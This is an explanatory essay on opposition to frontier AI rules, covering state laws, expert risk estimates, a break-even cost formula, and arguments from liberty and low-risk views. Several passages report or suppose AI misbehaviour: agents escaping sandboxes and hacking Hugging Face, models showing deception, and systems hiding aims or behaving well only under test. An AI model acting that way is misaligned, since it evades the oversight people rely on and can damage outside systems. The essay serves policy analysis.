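# Why People Oppose Frontier AI Rules: Low Risk Estimates and Other Reasons

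## Frontier AI rules, risk estimates and how to test an objection

Frontier AI rules are legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They range from requiring a developer to publish a safety plan to forbidding it to train or release a model without a government's approval. Supporters mainly fear that these models could cause death or damage on a very large scale by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping their developers' control.

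Some people oppose frontier AI rules because they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Others hold libertarian or free-speech principles that conflict with a licensing office, have money at stake, or doubt that regulators can do the job. One speech or open letter often mixes several of these reasons, which makes it hard to tell what would change an opponent's mind. If disaster came to seem likely, people who oppose a rule only because they think the risk is low ought to drop their objection, but those who oppose it on principle would not have the same reason to do so.

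American lawmakers define frontier models mostly by the computing power used to train them. The usual threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Only a handful of models exceeded it when Illinois passed its law in 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws apply wherever users in the state can reach the model, so an Illinois statute in effect binds every major developer in the world.

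### From publishing a plan to a ban

A transparency rule requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but lets them release models without prior approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. The bill text from the California Legislature also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

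Under liability, a developer who causes harm through carelessness pays for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful. American tort law, under which injured people sue, already does some of this without any statute about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to keep tort law in place and add regulation to it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his passage on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei was answering people who think liability is enough by itself. Calling them "against regulation" can be misleading, because they want developers to pay for harm but object to officials inspecting developers beforehand.

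Outside audits add a check on what the developer reports. Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, copies most of the California and New York duties and also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley (2026), also a law firm, says the law moves developers from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. An auditor can embarrass a developer and expose it to a fine but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

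Licensing gives that power to a public authority, so a developer may not train or release a model until the authority approves. None of the three state laws requires such approval. The most prominent proposal in that direction is the outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, and some control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory testing, and that the government could block commercial releases and internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.

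A power to block is a little weaker than a licence, because a developer can release its model if the regulator is slow to act, whereas a licence would make it wait for approval. The strength of the power also depends on the threshold for using it. Anthropic's confidential draft of a bill would allow blocking only when a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The outline still belongs next to licensing, because the company would no longer make the final decision on release.

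Under a ban, developers cannot seek approval at all. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers and would outlaw the most dangerous ones. Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to reach an international agreement to slow down.

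Many people oppose one of these rules and accept another. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The Trump administration has resisted binding rules for frontier models but set up a voluntary regime by executive order in June 2026. Amodei has come to support stricter rules. Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 Amodei (2026) wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" and to treat AI models like airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Yet the November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

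People also disagree about which government should make the rules. Some who would accept a federal law want it to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may add to. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would give Washington more room on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes. So a vote against a bill may reflect a view about which government should act, and it is weak evidence of how dangerous the voter thinks AI is.

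### What a risk estimate measures

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to catastrophe or existential catastrophe from AI. Catastrophe here means a very large loss of life or property caused with or by AI, short of human extinction. Existential catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and people often call an estimate of its probability a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Nobody can count past AI catastrophes the way an insurer counts house fires, so each estimate is a judgement, however exact the number looks. The economist and columnist Harford (2026) makes fun of the practice for this reason in *The problem with P(doom)*, asking "why not just make up a number" when the question depends on so many things.

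Estimates of AI risk became a public matter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the company, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

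Those two weeks gave many people the impression that experts in general put the odds of extinction somewhere between 10% and 20%. The broadest recent panel points much lower. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the question to AI experts, to members of the public, and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) set the experts' answers beside those of four leading AI models. The medians differ enormously according to the event in question:

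| Event | By | Experts | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% | AI models 0.47% |
| The same | 2050 | 2% | AI models 6% |
| The same | 2100 | 5% | AI models 12.3% |

The same experts think a serious AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050 and a civilisation-scale one has about a 2% chance. A journalist could accurately quote either estimate as "what experts think about AI catastrophe". A third study, Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, falls in between. It reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. With business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, meaning something like a million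 deaths or $100 billion in losses. This is compatible with the 0.3% estimate for 2030 because that estimate was for a much larger disaster, since 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people.

Estimates of extinction need still more care. Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so it cannot be more likely than a death toll of that size. Yet Hubinger's "more than 10%" for extinction is at least twice the probability that the median expert gives, even by 2100, to more than a tenth of humanity dying. Changing definitions would not remove this disagreement. A p(doom) can also include permanent loss of control without mass death, which the panel's question excludes. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Amodei a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, but others have repeated that number as a p(doom). Anyone who compares it with the experts' 2%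 may therefore be comparing different outcomes.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The institute asked its experts to consider a slow scenario, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate of a catastrophe on the 10% scale was 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 in the slow scenario, and 1% and 5% in the fast one. An opponent of rules who calls the danger remote may be forecasting slow progress in AI, and the next few years can test that forecast in a way that a p(doom) can't be tested.

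Question wording also affects survey estimates of AI risk. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 5% for extinction or something like it. AI Impacts defends the result in its *FAQ* by pointing out that four versions of the question gave similar answers, with one at 10%. Critics replied, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking about extinction at all puts the idea forward. An open-ended survey gives them some support. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and the team concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not name existential threat. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more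 likely.

### The break-even estimate

A high risk estimate does not by itself justify a rule, and a low one does not rule it out. That depends on what the rule costs and what it achieves, and a short piece of arithmetic keeps those apart. Let p be the risk estimate, meaning the probability of the disaster if there is no rule, and let L be the loss the disaster would bring. The expected loss without the rule is p × L. The rule removes a share r of the risk (its effectiveness), costs C, and may create some new risk a of an equally bad outcome. With the rule, the expected loss and the cost together come to (p × (1 − r) + a) × L + C. The rule is worth having if this second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

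p × r × L > C + a × L

Solving for p gives the break-even estimate, the risk estimate above which the rule does more good than harm:

break-even estimate = (C ÷ L + a) ÷ r

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world economy produces in a year, and a rule would cost $100 billion over its life, or 0.2% of that loss. If the rule removes 10% of the risk and creates none, the break-even estimate is 0.2% ÷ 10%, or 2%, and anyone whose estimate is higher should want the rule. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk, the break-even estimate rises to 20%. If the rule removes 10% of the risk but also adds a 1% chance of an equal disaster, perhaps by pushing development to a country that takes less care, the break-even estimate is 1.2% ÷ 10%, or 12%.

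If r is zero or negative, no risk estimate is high enough to justify the rule, because even someone certain of disaster has no reason to want a rule that does nothing to prevent it. In this example, no estimate is high enough once r falls below 0.2%, because the break-even estimate then exceeds 100%.

The example shows that much of the disagreement over a rule can come from factors other than p. Say one person puts p at 5% and another puts it at 10%. If the rule adds no risk, both should support it when r is 10% and oppose it when r is 1%. In either case, settling which of them has the better risk estimate would not change the decision.

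It also shows what goes wrong when people mix up their estimates. The experts' 62% belongs to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Put it beside a $50 trillion loss and the invented rule appears to save $3.1 trillion, thirty-one times its cost. Put it beside the $100 billion loss to which it belongs and the rule saves $6.2 billion, a small fraction of its cost. (The true figure could be lower or higher, because an event with 50 deaths counts even if the damage is far below $100 billion, and some events would cost far more.)

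Opponents can make the opposite mistake with the 0.3%. That figure is the risk of more than 800 million deaths, and even at a low $1 million a life, the loss comes to $800 trillion. The break-even estimate for a rule with the same cost and 10% effectiveness then falls to about 0.13%. So a person who relies only on the 0.3% has not yet refuted the rule and also needs an argument about r or a.

Extinction is the limiting case. As L grows without bound, C ÷ L approaches zero and the break-even estimate approaches a ÷ r, so compliance costs no longer affect the result. An opponent who accepts that extinction is possible then has to argue about whether the rule removes more danger than it adds.

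How well a rule would work is as much a guess as the risk is, though people argue about it less. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next, in the hope of gaining time for safety work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would carry on with the slightly older model already in use. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" in the earlier of his two essays. This criticism doesn't depend on the risk being low. Noetel's survey offers some evidence on the other side. When its experts supposed that governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with a better than 10% chance of catastrophe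 fell from 18 to 5. So the experts believed that r is well above zero for mitigation as a whole, though they were not judging any particular law.

In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating the danger as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The formula can account for this because p is the risk without the rule, while r and a cover everything the rule changes. But p still depends on what companies would do voluntarily, so someone who trusts them to be careful will have a lower p.

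### What each objection disputes

Each of the four reasons for opposing rules concerns a different part of the calculation. People who think catastrophe unlikely dispute p. People who doubt regulators dispute r, since an agency that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one removes little risk. Some also claim that a is large, because a bad agency can make matters worse. For people with money at stake, the term is C. A developer bears the cost of a delayed release itself, while most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. A rule can therefore be a net loss for the developer and a net benefit for the public, even when nobody is mistaken about the probabilities.

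Arguments from liberty are harder to place. Someone may count lost freedom as part of C, or the abuse of government power as part of a, which makes the right-hand side of the sum larger. But many who argue from liberty hold a side constraint, a moral limit on action that is not traded off against good results. Most people hold at least one. They would refuse to let the police torture a suspect's child to get a confession, without first asking how likely the confession was. Someone who thinks a ban on publishing software violates such a limit rejects the sum itself, so no value of p will change their mind.

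We can test an objection by raising p while keeping the objector's other assumptions fixed. If the objection no longer holds, it was a claim about risk, and evidence about risk should settle it. If it still holds, the objector needs to explain their assumptions about r, a, C or the constraint, and reassurance that AI is safe does not strengthen the objection.

The same test can be applied to supporters by asking whether they would still want the rule if p were almost zero. Some would, with good reason, because a cheap transparency rule has a low break-even estimate. Others would want it for reasons they had not mentioned. Critics already suspect this of Amodei and call his outline regulatory capture, meaning that a rule is turned to benefit the firms it governs.

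Crossing the two questions, how high a person's risk estimate is and whether they support rules, gives four groups:

| | Supports rules | Opposes rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk estimate | Wants strong rules because the danger is great | Accepts the danger and thinks the rule useless, harmful or wrong |
| Low risk estimate | Wants rules for other harms, or finds a mild rule cheap enough | Sees little danger and so little to gain |

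All four cells have people in them, though public debate tends to assume that everyone sits in the top left or the bottom right. A January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) is firmly in the top left. Its author thinks human extinction could be "more likely than not" and calls for an international ban on more powerful systems. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, is in the bottom right. He has long dismissed fears of extinction, and he opposed SB 1047. The critics in Scientific American belong in the bottom left. They doubt the extinction forecasts and want governments to regulate what AI already does to privacy, labour rights and people who suffer discrimination, though not all of those rules would be frontier AI rules.

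The top right cell, which people most often overlook, holds those who take the danger seriously and fear that licensing would concentrate power or hand the lead to someone worse. Who belongs there depends on the rule. Amodei, who puts the risk at 25%, is in the top left on mandatory testing with a power to block, but in the top right on a pause.

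## Opposition based on a low estimate of the risk

Opponents of strict frontier AI rules often say that people exaggerate the danger. They may mean that a catastrophe is improbable, that nobody can know how probable it is, or that society can contain the harm as it appears. The same person often makes all three claims together, but each affects the case for a rule differently, and only the first is a low estimate of the risk.

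### The claim that catastrophe is improbable

LeCun makes this claim more bluntly than anyone else of his standing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn of catastrophe. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is equally untroubled by a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LeCun said the agents did what people had asked and escaped because their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

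Yann LeCun explained in Seoul on 12 October why he dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, according to Park (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have. He also said that AI improves gradually and field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule us.

If LeCun is right, p is close to zero and almost no rule is worth its cost. But his point about reproducing knowledge applies to today's systems, and licensing is mainly meant for later ones. He himself wants researchers to build a different kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. His exception for software also matters, because AI could use software skills to attack other computers or help build its own successors. The argument that progress will be gradual is stronger, since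 gradual progress would give people time to notice trouble and respond.

LeCun also said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. Jets are safe partly because public authorities certify them before they carry passengers, and Amodei uses the same comparison to argue for mandatory tests. In the break-even formula, p is the risk without the rule, so an estimate that is low only because it assumes somebody will impose standards doesn't show that p is low. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes them less likely to avoid preventable accidents on their own.

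He also argues from history. On 22 November he accused Amodei of having hyped the danger for seven years in order to outlaw open models, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research vice president, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later scored the credibility of its text out of ten, giving the full model 6.91 and a version half its size 6.72. So the alarm about that model was mistaken, which is a reason to trust later alarms from the same people a little less, but it is almost no evidence about what a far more capable model could do.

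Machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, whereas a parent or an employer can influence a person only from outside, through reward and punishment. Training adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour developers want. A network that used some of its capacity for a secret plan would do its assigned work less well, so training should tend to remove the plan. Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy for a model to learn because they appear throughout its training text. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

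In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio disputes the premise. He writes that engineers design how a system learns, not how it behaves, and that what it learns is so complex and opaque that hidden intentions are hard to rule out. Engineers can read every number in a network without understanding them. Training also removes a secret aim only if the aim worsens the model's performance on something that the training measures.

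Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, base their argument on how organisations adopt technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. It discusses the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs long before anyone gave it that much power, and that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down at once.

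This works well against a system that misreads its orders, but less well against one that behaves during the tests and misbehaves later, because such a system would pass the early jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI itself to help detect it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face pose another problem for their argument. By LeCun's account, the agents were meant to be in sandboxes, so they reached outside systems without anyone deciding they had earned that access.

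### The claim that nobody can know the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not rely on any estimate of the risk, and they don't offer a low one themselves. They say forecasters have no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no reliable model from which to deduce the odds, whereas astronomers can partly deduce the odds of an asteroid impact from a model. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

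In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with financial incentives to do so. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the group ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish on a chart of the results.

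A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe about extinction risk, because forecasting scores barely register errors about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She overestimates every event less likely than that, some of them enormously. Yet under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that written probabilities at least let us track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting progress, but it doesn't help with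 extinction, because someone can be excellent at predicting next year's models and still be wrong about the chance of extinction by a factor of a thousand.

The argument also undercuts confident claims that the risk is low, because if past events can't support a 10% estimate, they can't support a 0.01% estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line drawn through deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe only current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

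Uncertainty about p doesn't always change whether the formula favors a rule. The invented rule costs $100 billion and removes 10% of the risk. If every human life is valued at $1 million, extinction would cost about $8,000 trillion, and the rule's break-even estimate is about 0.0125%, provided it creates no new danger. Both tournament groups' medians are far above that, so the rule is worthwhile whichever group is right. But if the rule also adds a 0.1% chance of extinction by some other route, the break-even estimate rises to about 1%, which is between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. The decision then depends on which group is right, and we have no way to find out.

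A reader of the 2024 essay objected in a comment that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. They partly answer the objection in the 2025 essay, where they accept that the effects of every policy are uncertain, even in direction, and recommend measures that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, because they think a government should not limit people's liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That argument rests on a principle about legitimate government, which a forecast could not refute.

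### The claim that society can contain the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of licensing, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Much of this work happens before any harm occurs, though people sometimes describe it as waiting for harm and cleaning up afterwards. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and AI tools that let hospitals and power companies find security flaws in their own software before attackers do.

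They argue that developers can't build most of this protection into a model. A model that helps write a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Spam filters, browsers and trained staff can catch the theft, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Resilience changes the formula because it leaves less risk for a rule to reduce. If better defences would remove half of the risk with or without a licensing office, the office can reduce only the remaining half, so the estimate needed to justify it doubles, for instance from 2% to 4%. Licensing may also weaken the defences, which raises a. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to reduce the number of companies that make advanced models, so that one flaw could affect every product built on the same model. Defenders could lose access to the best tools while determined attackers trained their own.

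In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but thought that the dangers of AI in biology and cyberattacks could justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues that models with openly published weights are only months behind the most capable closed ones. A licensing rule that exempted those models would therefore delay these dangers by a few months, and one that covered them would have to control what people may publish.

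Some people who consider the risk low also point to the history of computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have become mainly tools for defence. Those who make this argument acknowledge that the change took time, and that teenagers could bring down major websites when internet worms were new.

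Resilience is most useful against smaller catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, because society can recover from them but not from extinction. Releasing a model openly also makes containment harder. In the 2023 Senate testimony that LeCun reposted in November, Amodei pointed out that a company can cut off a user of a model that it runs itself, but loses all control once it releases the model for anyone to copy. After that, every defence has to work without the company's control over the model.

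Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on it "underwhelming". It requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to cooperate, which they admit the American federal government does badly. People who oppose licensing because they think officials are incompetent should expect less from resilience too. But resilience spreads the work over hospitals, software companies, laboratories and many public bodies, so one bad office does less damage.

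### A small probability of a vast loss

Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe may still favour safety measures. One writer on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, estimates a 2.76% chance that AI will doom humanity within 15 years. The writer values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more, and concludes that even a person who puts the chance of doom at one in a thousand should be willing to pay $1 trillion to prevent it.

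The arithmetic is right only if the trillion dollars removes the whole risk. If it removes a tenth, the most worth paying is $100 billion. So this argument, like any other, depends on how effective the rules are. Still, $100 billion would pay for a great deal of auditing, and the writer calls for mild rules that leave room for innovation, not a ban. The writer also wants supporters of the technology to help draft the rules before angry voters demand worse ones. That is a reason to support mild rules at almost any value of p.

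Bengio writes that when the possible loss is extinction, we should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and that the arguments he has heard fall well short of this. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. Both sides agree that the evidence is poor, so much of their quarrel over it is about who should have to prove their case.

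In *Rules for Robots* (2023), the economist Broughel, who works at the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects that people defend AI rules by saying that any cost is worth bearing to reduce even the most remote chance of the end of humanity. He calls this argument "Pascal's mugging", a name coined in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can keep promising more until even a tiny chance of the reward seems worth more than the wallet. In such cases, Broughel would put the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works.

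Narayanan and Kapoor compare the same reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They add that the problem arises even when the stakes are finite. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which would be enough to justify stopping AI development altogether, and they think it "incredibly unwise" to do that based on a guess.

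Opponents are right that reasoning from such large stakes is too strong, because it would justify any rule that slightly reduced the risk without adding any, however expensive the rule was. But the same stakes also make any danger the rule creates more serious, so their size does not determine whether the rule does more good than harm.

The comparison with the mugger also fits some estimates much better than others. Pascal's odds are so low because the mugger has given him no reason to believe the promise. Belrose and Pope had argued at length that the danger is small, and their estimate was still 1%. People routinely insure against house fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Anyone who calls a 1% estimate a mugging has to argue that it should be far lower or, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that such estimates have no basis.

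### If the estimate went up

Broughel writes that "the most stringent oversight mechanisms can make sense" when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He would accept legal limits on access to a piece of AI software if it would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. In the same paper he argues that resilience should be the default, using a table of eight scenarios. Resilience is better than prevention in four of them, where the technology is impossible or harmless or prevention cannot work, and it is worse in none. But the table leaves the choice open wherever there is a real danger and a workable way to prevent it, so it is weak support for a default.

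Belrose and Pope argue mainly about how large the risk is, so evidence that training fails to control AI systems would count directly against their case. LeCun's opposition rests only partly on his risk estimate, which he has not revised in 2026, even after the summer's incidents. In June, when the United States blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, he compared the move to banning the printing press (Kitson 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). That objection is about who may have knowledge, so a higher estimate of the danger would not by itself remove it.

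Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose licensing even if they thought misuse was more dangerous. With limited exceptions, they wrote in 2025, measures that restrict who can have powerful AI "decrease resilience and thus worsen AI risks in the long run". On that view, r is low and a is positive, and a higher p mostly makes resilience more urgent. Their views in 2026 support this, because they had become more worried but had barely changed their policy. In 2025 they thought that AI tended to favour defenders in cybersecurity. By May 2026 they were warning that it might upset the balance and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be "at real risk". They accepted that restricting access might help in the short run, but they still preferred resilience, and they warned that governments that neglect it may be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective". They never opposed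 every frontier AI rule, and they say both camps agree on measures such as transparency and auditing.

In *AI is not normal technology*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong rejects their view of AI but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because with a technology this abnormal, it would be too dangerous for a country to slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up.

A higher estimate of the risk of losing control to a superintelligent system would change this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that limiting who has powerful AI might help to contain such a system, and that spreading open models, which they favour, might help to unleash one. They therefore advise governments to improve their "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan writes that the normal-technology view holds "unless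 and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but still say that resilience "must become central". In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Opponents and supporters of licensing could both watch the results, but a warning is useful only if governments can act on it in time. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place, and that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every mental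 task. Anyone who plans to change course when the evidence arrives therefore needs to decide beforehand what would count as evidence and have the law ready.

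## Opposition based on liberty and free speech

Some opponents of frontier AI rules think the state should not decide who may build or publish software, however great the danger. Licensing ultimately relies on force, because a company that trains a model without permission faces fines or prosecution. Libertarians think the state should use force only to protect people's rights, so they ask whose rights the company has violated. In the United States, opponents also have a legal argument, because the Constitution protects speech and AI developers produce a great deal of code and text.

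### A presumption and a constraint

Many people who argue from liberty presume that people should be free unless someone gives a good enough reason to restrict them. On this view, lost freedom is one more cost in the break-even formula. The hypothetical rule from earlier cost $100 billion and had a break-even estimate of 2%. Someone who counts the lost freedom as another $400 billion has a break-even estimate of 10%. That person is harder to persuade than an economist who counts only compliance costs, but would still support the rule if their risk estimate were high enough. If the disaster is extinction, lost freedom barely raises the break-even estimate, and the same is true of any other cost.

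A side constraint can't be outweighed in this way. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who named the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that people have rights that nobody may violate, even to prevent more violations by others. If licensing violates such a right, it is as wrong at a risk estimate of 50% as at 1%. But in a footnote, Nozick left open whether people may break these constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror", which would surely include human extinction. Someone who accepts that exception holds a presumption with a very high threshold rather than an absolute constraint.

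A constraint against coercion protects only people who are not violating anyone else's rights. For example, a libertarian who opposes every tax will still let the police stop a man who is shooting at his neighbours. Whether the constraint protects an AI developer therefore depends on whether exposing other people to a risk violates their rights.

### What writers at Cato and Reason argue

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues mostly from the presumption that entrepreneurs should be free to use general-purpose technologies. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) wants the law to respond narrowly to specific problems, such as cybersecurity, and wants lawmakers to check whether existing rules already cover a concern before writing new ones. Huddleston compares predicting AI's path in 2026 with predicting the internet's path in 1996, and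 notes that European privacy law delayed the launch of several AI products in Europe. This argument is a good reason not to write detailed rules for today's products, but it is weaker against a duty to test for one dangerous ability, because that duty requires no forecast of how the technology will be used.

Some of Cato's case rests on a low risk estimate. Huddleston published *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* in September 2026, during the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. That same month, Cato's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* featured the journalist Rikki Schlott, who is suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue. Schlott has a point, since a rise in public alarm is weak evidence that the danger has risen.

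Kevin Frazier, an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, wrote in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) that the risks from frontier models, including loss of control, are "very much real". FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, and some AI companies and lawmakers want a similar body for AI. Frazier objects that a single private regulator could shut a company out of the market by refusing to certify its models. He argues that courts would then require close government supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

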